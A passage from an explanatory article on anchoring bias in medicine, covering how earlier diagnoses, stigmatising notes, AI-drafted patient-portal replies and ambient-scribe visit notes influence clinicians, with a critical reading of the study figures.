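In *Expertise and Anchoring Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Liaw, Welsh and colleagues found that 124 people, from medical students to practising physicians, anchored on an earlier assessment to a similar degree whatever their level of training. The Basel figures therefore may not mean that experience protects doctors.

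Earlier diagnoses can also sway specialists giving second opinions. In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), Joann Elmore and colleagues came close to observing what the same doctor would have concluded without seeing the earlier diagnosis. According to MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known*, 149 skin pathologists read biopsies without the first pathologist's report, then read them again with it at least a year later. Physician's Weekly (2022) reports that, across 5,322 interpretations, the earlier diagnosis moved the pathologists towards both more and less severe conclusions, and sometimes from a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one.

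Before the experiment, 31% of the pathologists said they take no account of first reports. Those reports raised the risk of upgrading a diagnosis by 29% in this group and by 64% among colleagues who acknowledged some influence, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to MDedge. The two groups were almost identical for downgrading, so asking reviewers whether they were influenced is evidently a poor way to find out.

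### Wording that changes treatment

A note can also steer its reader without giving a wrong diagnosis. Mary Catherine Beach, Anna Goddu and colleagues randomly assigned 413 medical students and residents to read one of two notes about a fictional 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease who had come to an emergency department in severe pain. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Words Matter* (2018) prints some of the paired sentences. In the neutral note, he has 8 to 10 pain crises a year and typically needs opioids for them, and his girlfriend is at his side. In the other, he is "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently", and his girlfriend is on the bed with her shoes on, asking for a bus token.

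Readers of the stigmatising note averaged 20.3 on a scale of attitudes toward the patient from 7 to 35, where higher is more positive, and readers of the neutral note averaged 25.1. Only the residents, a little under half of the participants, also chose how to treat his pain. Their choices averaged 4.7 after the stigmatising note and 5.3 after the neutral one, on a scale of treatment intensity from 2 to 7. Many participants could pick out the loaded phrases when asked, but even those who recognised the language as stigmatising tended to think less of the patient and treat his pain less aggressively.

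The researchers describe the notes as medically identical, which is fair for the diagnosis and vital signs, but some of the paired phrases differ in more than tone. The stigmatising note changes "He is in obvious distress" to "He appears to be in distress", and reports no relief from drugs "he says he has already taken". A resident could reasonably take this to mean that a colleague who had examined the patient doubted his account. The experiment therefore shows that one doctor's doubts can pass to another through a note and change the treatment, but it can't separate the effects of two kinds of framing, insulting words and apparent evidence.

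The note also contained about 20 such differences, and real notes are usually milder. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* found stigmatising language about diabetes, substance use or chronic pain in about 1 in 40 hospital admission notes. Such language is more common in notes about patients like the one in the experiment. EMJ's *Bias In Sickle Cell Disease Documentation* reports negative descriptors in 15% of notes about people with sickle cell disease.

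### Does a diagnosis gain force as it is passed on?

Diagnostic momentum is a stronger claim than anchoring, since it requires each doctor's acceptance of a diagnosis to make the next doctor more likely to accept it. This might happen because the third reader sees that two doctors already agree. If readers instead judged independently, and each accepted a wrong diagnosis 41% of the time, as in van den Berge and colleagues' average scores, all three would accept only about 7% of wrong diagnoses.

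None of the experiments above tested this, because none followed a record past its first reader. The Basel trial suggests how it could happen. Doctors who had heard "pulmonary embolism" were more likely to order a blood test for clots and examine the patient's legs, and less likely to give heart medication. The next doctor would have opened a chart showing several investigations for a clot, which could make a clot look like the team's considered view.

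The triage study follows a label across a single handover, from nurse to emergency doctor. The groups had similar rates of diagnosed clots a month later, so someone had evidently reconsidered. This counts mildly against momentum, but Ly and colleagues did not trace what the later notes contained, so they cannot show whether the heart failure label disappeared from them or doctors found the clots despite it.

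Most of the other support is indirect. The case of the woman who died of tuberculosis under a diagnosis of heart failure illustrates momentum, but people write up such cases because they ended badly, and a case report can't show how often the next doctor corrects the mistake. Teaching articles draw lessons from cases like this. *In reply* (2016), for instance, recommends a "diagnostic time out" when the findings stop fitting the diagnosis. Doctors surveyed for *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan* ranked anchoring first among the biases behind their own errors, but they already knew how those cases had turned out. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review, found three studies of anchoring, which used interviews, a registry and other qualitative work.

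Patients and doctors recognise the pattern. In focus groups run by Vanka, Johnston and colleagues (2025) for *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes*, a resident complained that "polysubstance use disorder" gets copied from note to note with no detail. A patient who kept having to correct the record thought "everyone has assumed the person before them has done it", meaning checked it. These accounts make momentum plausible, but estimating its size would take an experiment in which several doctors see the same patient in turn, each writing notes for the next, with the first diagnosis assigned at random.

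### When relying on a colleague makes sense

Van den Berge and colleagues warn against concluding that doctors should disregard each other's suggested diagnoses. They argue that these suggestions are probably right most of the time, so ignoring them would be "ineffective and even unwarranted". Half the suggestions in their experiment were wrong, a much higher share than doctors would see at work. A resident who usually trusts colleagues could therefore do well on the ward despite doing badly in the experiment.

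How much a suggested diagnosis helps depends on how well the doctor would have done without it. In Basel, students given no diagnosis made four errors in 52 attempts and students given the correct one made three, so the correct suggestion barely helped. By the break-even calculation used for the prescribing alerts, suggestions would have done net harm if more than about 3% of them were wrong. Even if the correct diagnosis had prevented all four errors, that limit would be only about 10%. A suggestion that might be wrong was worth much more to interns who couldn't recognise a twisted ovary.

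The triage label may also have had benefits. For each clot that emergency doctors missed when the note mentioned heart failure, about 31 fewer patients were tested for one. Some of those tests are scans that use radiation and contrast dye, and few would have found anything. Whether avoiding them justified the missed clots depends on how much the delay in diagnosis mattered, which is unknown.

Leaving information out of a chart has its own risks. Somnath Saha, who worked on the sickle cell experiment, told Undark in *The Invisible Effect Medical Notes Could Have on Care* (2023) that doctors should record when a patient isn't taking a medicine, so that the next doctor doesn't overprescribe. Ly and colleagues propose the narrower change of showing emergency doctors the symptoms at triage but not the diagnosis. Doctors would lose little information when the diagnosis is elsewhere in the chart,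 but patients could still tell them the diagnosis.

Relying on an earlier diagnosis is harder to defend when the reader's job is to check it. A ward doctor who accepts a good colleague's diagnosis will usually treat the right disease, but a pathologist who does the same in a second opinion has not given the patient an independent check. Most of the pathologists in Elmore's trial preferred to see the earlier diagnosis, but the researchers concluded that second readers should not see it "if the goal is to obtain an independent diagnostic" judgment (quoted in Medical Xpress, *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations*, 2022).

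## AI-drafted replies to patients

Patients can send questions to their doctors between visits through a *patient portal*, a website or app connected to the medical record. In the United States, the number of these messages rose sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high. Epic now offers hospitals a tool that drafts replies for clinicians to edit and send. Even a two-line reply can contain a clinical decision, because it often has to tell the patient whether to wait or come in that day. Replies are also quick to write by hand, so researchers can easily find out what doctors would say without a draft.

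### Six oncologists, with and without drafts

*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) compared replies that doctors wrote by hand with GPT-4 drafts that they edited. The study, at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, used 100 messages from invented cancer patients, each with a short summary of the patient's diagnosis, treatment, medicines and last visit. GPT-4 generated the cases from an oncologist's examples, and the oncologist corrected them. Six radiation oncologists each answered 26 messages by hand. In a second stage, each edited GPT-4's drafts for 26 messages until the replies were fit to send. The researchers did not tell them where the drafts came from.

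*The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance*, a 2023 preprint by Chen, Guevara and colleagues, includes a sample case in its instructions to the doctors. A 55-year-old man two weeks into chemotherapy and radiotherapy for lung cancer is more tired than usual and asks whether he should worry. The handwritten reply asks what other symptoms he has and which tasks he is struggling with, then tells him that this tiredness is normal and when it usually peaks. GPT-4's draft begins by stating that the information is sufficient, asks him no questions, and gives five tips on matters such as naps, diet and relaxation.

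Handwritten replies averaged 34 words, drafts 169 and edited replies 160. Two physicians who had not answered any messages labelled the replies for ten kinds of content, such as education, a clarifying question or advice to come in urgently. The drafts told the patient to come in, urgently or otherwise, less often than the handwritten replies did, and less often named a step the doctor would take, such as ordering a test. They more often explained the condition at length, suggested self-care and described what to do if things got worse.

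The edited replies had much the same mix of content as the drafts. The difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.81), but the difference between edited and handwritten replies was (p < 0.0001). A p-value of 0.81 doesn't prove that the edited replies and drafts had the same mix, and the test compared totals across all the replies, so it can't show how often doctors followed individual drafts.

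The doctors also agreed with each other much more when they had drafts. The measure here is *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chen and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.10 for handwritten replies and 0.52 for edited ones. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose, with invented figures, that two doctors each tell 20% of patients to come in urgently. If they picked the patients at random, they would still agree in 68% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). With a kappa of 0.10 they would agree in about 71% of cases, and with a kappa of 0.52 in about 85%.

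They conclude that doctors who are supposed to use the model to phrase their own assessment of the patient may be adopting the model's assessment instead. They describe the pattern as "suggesting an automation bias and anchoring".

### Other reasons the replies might converge

According to the preprint, the second stage used new cases, so the experiment can't show whether answering the same patients first would have kept the doctors from converging on the drafts. The published article is ambiguous on this point, saying that each doctor evaluated 26 messages "in both stages", which could mean the same 26. If it did, the result would count against commit-first review, because the doctors would have converged on the drafts despite having already answered those patients themselves.

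Shared content could have raised the kappas, but shared wording couldn't have done so directly, because the labels cover what a reply contains, not how it is phrased. If a draft explains when to call back and both doctors leave the explanation in, they agree on that label, even if neither would have thought it worth typing. Keeping education, self-care tips and backup plans takes no effort. Advice on whether the patient should come in today is a better test of judgment, but the evidence on it is weaker. Chen and colleagues compared two sets of replies, and the drop in advice to come in urgently was statistically significant in only one of them.

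The drafts may also have been good. Doctors who disagree at a kappa of 0.10 can't all be giving the best answer, so some convergence on a sound draft would be welcome. The oncologists found 58% of the drafts acceptable without edits, but judged that 12 of the 156 (7.7%) could cause severe harm or death if sent as written, usually because the draft misjudged how urgent the problem was. They edited the harmful drafts more than the others, so they evidently weren't accepting every draft uncritically. They may have been more watchful than usual, since they answered a survey after every case about how likely the draft was to cause harm. Nobody scored the final replies against a correct answer, so it is unclear whether the edited ones were better or worse for patients.

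Another weakness is that every doctor wrote by hand first and edited second, so they may have edited less because they were bored by then. *Editing with AI*, the study in which doctors changed only 34 of 144 drafts, randomised the order. Nine eye surgeons in India answered common questions about cataract surgery, some by hand, some by editing GPT-4o's drafts and some by telling the model what to revise. Handwritten answers averaged 90 characters and directly edited ones 335, so edited replies can stay close to long drafts even when the order is not fixed.

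One of those surgeons described a draft that changed the advice a patient received. It said the patient could take a "head bath" after one week. The surgeon would have said two weeks and hadn't changed their mind, but let the draft stand. A colleague thought the drafts could also "manipulate our thinking", which experiments on writing assistants test more directly.

The same study gives the best support for the view that drafts help. Other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer was written, rated the answers based on drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful. They rated 14 of the handwritten answers as harmful, compared with seven of the directly edited ones. Longer answers tend to look more complete, but short answers can also do harm. One low-rated answer told a patient who asked about resting after surgery to resume daily activities, with no exceptions. The surgeons also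 caught some errors, including a draft's claim that no needle goes into the eye.

"Automation bias" may also be the wrong name for what happened in Boston. In 31% of cases, the oncologists thought a person had written the draft, so they may have been deferring to a supposed colleague, much as the residents in the earlier experiments did when they accepted a suggested diagnosis.

The two studies are good evidence that drafts change what doctors send, but weaker evidence that drafts change what doctors think. The Indian study suggests that the change can be for the better.

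### How drafts differ from clinicians' own replies

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) also found low agreement among unaided clinicians in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* The Dartmouth College team collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and primary care clinicians at a rural US health system. The hospital had not adopted an AI tool for drafting replies, and the researchers generated the drafts themselves. Dartmouth's July 2026 announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, wrongly describes a portal that already uses AI to draft replies. The researchers set aside about 144,000 of the exchanges for training models and compared drafts with clinicians' replies on 700 messages.

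A language model scores a draft by checking each sentence of the clinician's reply for matching content in the draft. The score combines the share of the clinician's reply that the draft covers with the share of the draft that the clinician could keep. The best score among the large commercial models was 0.26, which is supposed to mean 26% less editing. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, the score was 0.24. By this measure, the best AI drafts were about as close to a clinician's reply as a colleague's reply would be, so a draft can differ greatly from what a doctor would have written without being a bad draft.

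The score assumes that clinicians would edit a draft until it matched the reply they would have written without it. But the Boston oncologists shortened drafts of 169 words by nine words on average, and the Indian surgeons left three-quarters of theirs unchanged. The score therefore may not predict well how much work clinicians would do. It is more useful as a measure of how much accepting a draft could change the reply.

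The researchers also classified what the replies contained. The drafts in this table come from three small open models working without special instructions.

| Share of replies containing | Clinicians, all 700 messages | Clinicians, replies actually sent | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 85% | 81% | 94% |
| A question about symptoms | 36% | 5% | 2% |
| A question about medication | 30% | 2% | 5% |
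| A medical assessment | 34% | 38% | 89% |
| A plan for tests or treatment | 19% | 27% | 82% |
| A backup plan if things get worse | 22% | 3% | 18% |

Seegmiller and colleagues emphasise that the models rarely ask questions, but their averages combine two kinds of clinician reply. For 400 of the messages, paid clinicians wrote what they would say with unlimited time, on a form with a separate box for each kind of content, including questions. The other 300 replies had actually been sent to patients, and only 5% of them asked about symptoms. Compared with ordinary practice, therefore, the drafts did not contain unusually few questions. They stood out for how often they told the patient what was wrong and what to do about it. The classifier that sorted the sentences made mistakes, particularly with assessments and plans, but probably not enough to explain gaps of more than 50 percentage points.

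In Boston the drafts contained fewer instructions and actions than the doctors' replies, while at Dartmouth they contained more plans. These findings may conflict partly because Chen and colleagues did not count hedged or conditional suggestions as actions. The models and clinicians also differed. Oncologists may readily call in patients who are in treatment, whereas primary care nurses avoid treating people by message. Drafts don't seem to lean towards more or less treatment in general, so which way they might steer a doctor has to be checked for each model and specialty.

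Checking the facts in an AI draft won't reveal that an important question is missing, as an example in Dartmouth's announcement shows. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft attributed the nausea to the medicine and suggested that she might need to adjust her diet. The doctor replied by asking whether she could be pregnant, a question missing from the draft.

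This tendency is fairly easy to change. Adding a short description of the eight kinds of content to the instructions raised the share of drafts that asked about symptoms from 2% to 26%. The share containing an assessment also rose slightly, to 94%, so the added questions did not replace assessments.

### Errors that most doctors missed

Joshua Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors notice when a draft is wrong in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 invented messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors' edits removed them. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient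 portal messages* describes the four:

- a misspelled medicine name
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to fix each error adequately, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. On average a doctor missed two-thirds of the wrong drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Five of the 20 caught the ketoacidosis. The sample is small, so if 13 of 20 doctors miss an error, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 85%.

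Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each wrong draft unchanged. Since 13 to 15 left the error in, another four to eight must have edited the draft and still missed it, though they would look attentive in an edit log.

Like the skin pathologists, the doctors were poor judges of their own review. In a survey afterwards, 95% called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% thought they were safe to use. The 75% must include at least 14 of the 19 doctors who had just sent a patient a wrong answer.

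Some of these misses are better evidence of steering than others. A doctor who overlooks a misspelling has proofread badly, but the draft hasn't changed their judgment about the patient. Vaccine advice changes often, so some of the doctors might have given the same outdated answer from memory. Missing the clot or the ketoacidosis is much closer to a changed decision, because the patient needed urgent care and the reply didn't say so.

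Even for those two, the size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment had no group that worked without drafts. A child with ketoacidosis may vomit and have stomach pain, and some doctors would probably think of a stomach bug on their own. But Medical Economics describes the child's signs as textbook, so it is hard to believe that 15 of 20 primary care doctors would have missed them without the draft. The draft raised the miss rate by 50 percentage points if only five would have missed them anyway, and by 25 points if ten would have.

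The doctors may have missed errors partly because most of the drafts had none, which Biro and colleagues suggest made them less vigilant. But 22% of these drafts were wrong, nearly three times the share that the Boston oncologists considered capable of severe harm. If vigilance does fall as errors become rarer, doctors in a hospital with a better system could miss a larger share of its mistakes, though there would be fewer to miss. Hospitals could test this by planting errors in routine work.

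The Boston and Baltimore studies were simulations, so no real patients were waiting for answers. In ordinary practice, doctors may read more carefully because a mistake could hurt someone they know, and they may remember facts about the patient that contradict the draft. But they may also face a full inbox at the end of a clinic, which the simulations left out. It isn't clear which difference matters more, so the miss rates in these studies could be higher or lower than in ordinary practice.

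### Why low use is only partly reassuring

Doctors in both experiments worked from the drafts they received, but in most real deployments clinicians can ignore the drafts, and they usually do. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, found 23 studies, seven of them set in working hospital systems. Clinicians in the early pilots used no more than about 20% of the drafts on average. In one deployment, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% after the hospital revised its instructions to the model and nurses joined, but clinicians sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise describes a near-universal need for edits before sending, whereas some of the doctors around Baltimore sent wrong drafts unedited.

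*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in 2023. The average clinician used 20% of the available drafts, ranging from 11% among primary care nurses to 44% among clinical pharmacists. Some frequent users of drafts wrote few replies, so the overall share of drafts used was lower, between 14% and 15%.

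Reported usage rates can also overstate how much of the AI's text doctors keep. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025), doctors at a hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies. In more than half of those, they kept hardly any of the draft, so only about a quarter of all 919 replies contained a meaningful amount of its text.

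Time records are a further hint that doctors don't send drafts unread. Doing so should save a lot of time, but the Stanford clinicians were no faster than before. In Groningen, replies that kept the draft's text took a median of 153 seconds and those started from a blank page took 157, although the drafted ones were longer (54 words against 34). New York University researchers found a saving of only about 20 seconds, or 7%, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. In another deployment covered by Hu and colleagues, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, and the published examples show them keeping the pleasantries while rewriting the substance, which is close to how hospitals hope review will work.

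But these figures measure how much of the draft's text doctors reuse, not how much the draft influences them. In Stanford and Groningen, doctors saw the draft next to the patient's message before choosing whether to start from it or from a blank page. A doctor who reads in the draft that a child probably has a stomach bug, dislikes the wording and writes a new reply with the same diagnosis counts as a non-user. In Groningen, doctors who chose a blank page did so after a median of 34 seconds, compared with 53 for those who kept the draft's text. Some of the doctors who chose a blank page may barely have looked at the draft, which would limit its influence, but nobody recorded what they read.

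Doctors' choice of which drafts to use can also make the drafts look more influential than they are, because doctors presumably keep the ones they already agree with. Among the Groningen replies that kept a meaningful amount of the draft, the median overlap in words was 86%, which could reflect good selection as easily as deference. A study by Tai-Seale and colleagues, included in Hu and colleagues' review, came close to a design that could separate the two, because the doctors who received the drafting tool first were chosen at random. It measured the length of the replies and the time they took. The same design could show whether patients were less likely to be told to come in when their doctors had drafts.

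Clinicians may well use AI drafts more often as the drafts improve. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, had six clinicians rate replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5, while drafts from a hospital-managed system averaged 4.27 with GPT-4.1 and 4.39 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The clinicians also expected the hospital system's drafts to need less editing. Both models are now well behind the best available. Even with GPT-4, the neurologists in Groningen started from the draft 95% of the time. Being free to start from a blank page does little to protect patients when doctors so rarely do it, and a wrong draft will reach the patient unless the doctor notices the mistake while editing.

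## Visit notes drafted by ambient scribes

A doctor reviewing an ambient scribe's draft is better placed to judge it than one reviewing a drafted reply to a patient. The doctor has just seen the patient and has usually formed an opinion, and often voiced it, before the draft appears, so the draft is less likely to influence the diagnosis. But a visit note also has to cover what the patient reported, what the examination showed and why one explanation seemed more likely than another, and the doctor has to check most of this from memory.

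### From recording to signature

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of the technology, describes two steps between the recording and the draft. Speech-recognition software first turns the conversation into a transcript that marks who is speaking. A large language model then writes a structured note from the transcript, sometimes also drawing on the patient's existing record.

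Speech recognition causes the first errors. The software often misses or mistranscribes short answers such as "mm-hm" (yes) and "uh-uh" (no). In a test on orthodontic records, one tool turned an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day into one to wear it for at least ten minutes. O'Kane and colleagues also report higher error rates for Black patients than for white patients, and for non-native English speakers than for native speakers.

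The language model then chooses what matters in the conversation, which heading to put it under and how firmly to state it. Framing enters mainly through these choices, which vary a good deal between products. In research that O'Kane and colleagues cite, only 35.8% of statements were consistent across different scribes' notes on the same visit.

SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) gives an example from *One note in three*, an August 2026 preprint in which Sebastian Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one mock consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint but then settled on a wrist brace. One scribe's note recorded the thumb splint as applied. Rebecca Andrews, a physician in Connecticut, describes a similar mistake in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*. Her patient said she could try to eat more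 meat for protein, and the software inferred that she was a vegetarian.

The draft's assessment can only come from what people said, apart from anything the model takes from the chart or makes up. A doctor who thinks a lump might be cancer may tell the patient only that a scan would be sensible, and the draft may then record the scan but not the doctor's concern about cancer. Andrews points out that scribes also miss body language and hesitation.

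Clinicians can adapt by saying more aloud. Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, interviewed 45 people and observed 16 hours of consultations during a pilot in the English Midlands. Clinicians there had to change how they spoke so that the software captured their reasoning. This may protect their judgment, because they have to put it into words before they see a draft. Saying more aloud doesn't help with suspicions they would rather not voice in front of the patient.

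Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than invented diagnoses, which at least appear in the note. A note with an omission may read perfectly well, so the reviewer has to remember what the patient said to notice the gap. A doctor who saw the patient ten minutes ago can often do this, but it gets harder at the end of a clinic, when a dozen visits are easy to confuse. Replaying the recording takes about as long as the visit did, and some products don't keep it.

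### What UC Davis physicians found in their drafts

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians, all volunteers, used a scribe for 7,545 notes. The hospital asked each to rate about 20 of their own drafts, and they rated 356 in total. They checked each draft for four kinds of problem and scored any they found from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent) for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

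| Problem in the draft | Drafts affected | Scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission: something the physician would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Confabulation: something nobody said | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion: something from the visit that the draft got wrong or attributed to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias: wording or gaps that could lead to unfair treatment | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

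About two-thirds of the drafts had none of these problems. Nineteen (5.3%) had at least one error that scored 4 or 5, though with a sample this size the true share could be from about 3% to 8%. One of these drafts included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan. Another wrongly recorded that a patient had diabetes. A third left out the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue, much as the handover for the woman who died of tuberculosis left out her weight loss.

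The following year, UC Davis extended scribes from physicians to nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose unions worried that the software would produce its own diagnoses and treatment plans. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* (Wright, Seaters and DeLemos, 2026) reports that the hospital assured them the product does not do this. It may not be designed to, but in the examples above, physicians using the same vendor's scribe had already found a diagnosis and a treatment in their drafts that were not their own.

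The vendor also measured how much the physicians edited, dividing the number of words they added, substituted or deleted by the number of words in the final note. For the 960 notes with usable data, the median was 9.0%, and 143 notes (14.9%) had no edits. Physicians' individual averages ran from 1.9% to 69.3%. Some of that range reflects specialty, since the median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in ear, nose and throat medicine. In the later pilot, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants kept 78% of the draft on average, and from 20% to 93% individually. In another scribe study (Harvey et al., 2026), clinicians said that 84% of notes needed changes to less than a quarter of the text.

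These percentages have the usual weaknesses of edit distance, and the vendor's formula adds another by counting new text as a change to the draft. If a physician leaves a 200-word draft untouched and types a 50-word assessment below it, the formula gives 50/250, or 20% changed. The vendor presents the share of text that clinicians keep as "effort reduction", but a clinician who never reads the draft also keeps all of it.

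### How many serious errors go unedited

The UC Davis figures invite an obvious calculation. If serious errors were no more and no less common in unedited notes than in others, the share of notes that were both seriously wrong and unedited would be

(19 / 356) × (143 / 960) ≈ 0.053 × 0.149 ≈ 0.008,

or about 8 notes in every 1,000. Across the whole pilot, that would be about 60 notes.

Taylor and colleagues don't report how heavily physicians edited the drafts they had rated as seriously wrong, so the real figure could be anywhere from zero to 53 per 1,000. It would be near zero if physicians corrected every serious error they saw, because those drafts would count as edited. A physician who notices an instruction to start aspirin will presumably delete it. The figure could also be higher than 8 per 1,000, because a long, complicated visit on a busy day may give the software more chances to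 make mistakes and the physician less time to check.

A more basic flaw in the calculation is that the 5.3% includes only errors the physicians noticed, which are the ones they were most likely to fix. The errors they missed are more worrying for a hospital, but these cannot appear in the physicians' own reports and can remain even in edited notes.

How much this matters depends on how good the physicians were at spotting errors, which nobody measured. If they noticed two-thirds of the serious ones, about 80 of every 1,000 drafts would contain a serious error, and the physicians would have missed it in 27 of them. If they noticed only a third, as the doctors around Baltimore did with wrong replies to patients, they would have missed a serious error in 107 of every 1,000 drafts. A third is probably too low for physicians who had been in the room, but they were still working from memory, usually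 about four hours after the visit, and they took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the survey.

Researchers who compare notes with transcripts tend to find more errors than physicians report. O'Kane and colleagues cite a confabulation rate of 1.47% of note sentences, with 44% of the confabulations serious enough to change the diagnosis or treatment. At those rates, about one in every eight 20-sentence drafts would contain a serious confabulation. The UC Davis physicians reported one for every 40 drafts. The systems and the definitions of "serious" differed, so errors the physicians missed may account for only part of the gap.

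Some features of the pilot have the opposite effect. The survey asked about specific kinds of error, which probably made the physicians more alert than usual. They could also count anything they would personally have included as an omission, though few such preferences would have scored 4 or 5. The software dates from 2024, and scribes have probably improved since. Taylor and colleagues recommend continued monitoring, including tracking the share of notes that nobody edits.

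### What UC Irvine clinicians changed

The best evidence that reviewers use their own judgment comes from the University of California, Irvine, which kept the draft and final versions of tens of thousands of note sections. Clinicians there could insert up to four drafted sections into a note (history, physical examination, results, and assessment and plan) and then edit them.

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, eight coders classified 713 edits in 200 notes. Forty per cent of the edits involved tests, procedures or orders, and 25.9% involved a diagnosis. For example, a clinician might change "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy", or clarify that a diagnosis was only a possibility. In these substantive edits, clinicians added knowledge that the draft lacked. But the researchers sampled only notes with edits, so the percentages don't measure how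 often clinicians left a drafted diagnosis unchanged.

Only 4.1% of those edits changed how certain a statement sounded. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, studied such changes in a much larger sample of 62,811 note sections. *Hedging* means signalling doubt, as when a doctor changes "has pneumonia" to "likely has pneumonia". Where clinicians reworded a sentence, they removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381. Overall, 3,440 sections became less certain and 2,516 became more certain. Zhou and colleagues conclude that clinicians tend to make drafts more tentative.

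Much of the increase in hedging seems to come from longer text, which makes it less reassuring as a sign that reviewers thought about the diagnoses and softened them. In the sections with any hedging before or after the rewording, the reworded text grew from an average of 12.8 words to 19.8. This works out to about 5.5 hedges per 100 words before editing and 5.3 after, so clinicians added hedges roughly in proportion to the words they added. The word list also contains 386 terms that signal doubt and only 46 that signal certainty, and it counts "if" and "or". The most common swap, from "likely" to "possibly", does look like a judgment about the patient, but it occurred only 71 times. In 89.5% of the sections, the reworded text had no hedging edits.

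These figures leave out the sentences that clinicians deleted or added. Across the same sections, clinicians deleted 216,199 sentences and added 165,939, compared with 52,542 that they reworded. The added sentences contained almost 78,000 hedges, but Zhou and colleagues did not count the hedges in the deleted ones, so it is unknown whether the edits increased or reduced hedging overall.

In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined whether clinicians translate patients' everyday language into medical terms. Clinicians seldom did this word for word. Direct replacements, such as "hypertension" for "high blood pressure", made up about 1.2% of the everyday terms that clinicians removed. Everyday terms fell by 28% between draft and final note, and medical terms by 29%. The researchers describe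 the clinicians as "compressors and organizers" of drafts that contain too much.

Part of that compression may come from sections that clinicians discarded whole. In a companion study, Zhou's team excluded sections with no final text, about a third of the total. The remaining sections grew slightly during editing, from an average of 205.4 words to 209.5. Cho and colleagues don't mention a similar exclusion. Discarding a section may be a clearer sign of independence than trimming it, although a clinician might discard one because they prefer their own template.

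Clinicians also differed widely in how much they edited the drafts. Among the 207 with enough notes to classify, 28 cut the drafts heavily, 175 made moderate changes, and four left the medical and everyday terms unchanged in every section. Specialty did not clearly explain the differences. Hospital-wide figures can therefore mask a few clinicians who may not be reviewing the drafts at all.

The companion study, *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), searched 66,297 draft and final sections for 251 words and phrases that can stigmatise patients. At least one appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final sections. Editing removed 4,014 of these terms and added 7,253. The increase is probably real, but many of the terms are harmless in context. For example, about a third of the matches in the drafts were "control", a word doctors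 can hardly avoid when writing about blood pressure.

The words clinicians added most often were "states" (1,176 times) and "apparently" (853 times). Both can cast doubt on a patient's account, like the phrases in the stigmatising note about the man with sickle cell disease. Clinicians also added "poor historian", meaning a patient who gives an unreliable history, but only 11 times. Some of these reviewers were imposing their own view of the patient, which arguably made the record worse. Reviewers who use their own judgment can correct a draft's mistakes and still add their own prejudices to the note.

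Together, the UC Irvine studies are strong evidence that clinicians don't simply sign the drafts they receive. They are weaker evidence against steering, because edits don't show what the clinicians would have written without a draft. Zhou's team plans to compare notes from before and after clinicians began using the scribes, which would help, though doctors and patients may have changed in other ways over the same period.

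### How drafts compare with clinicians' own notes

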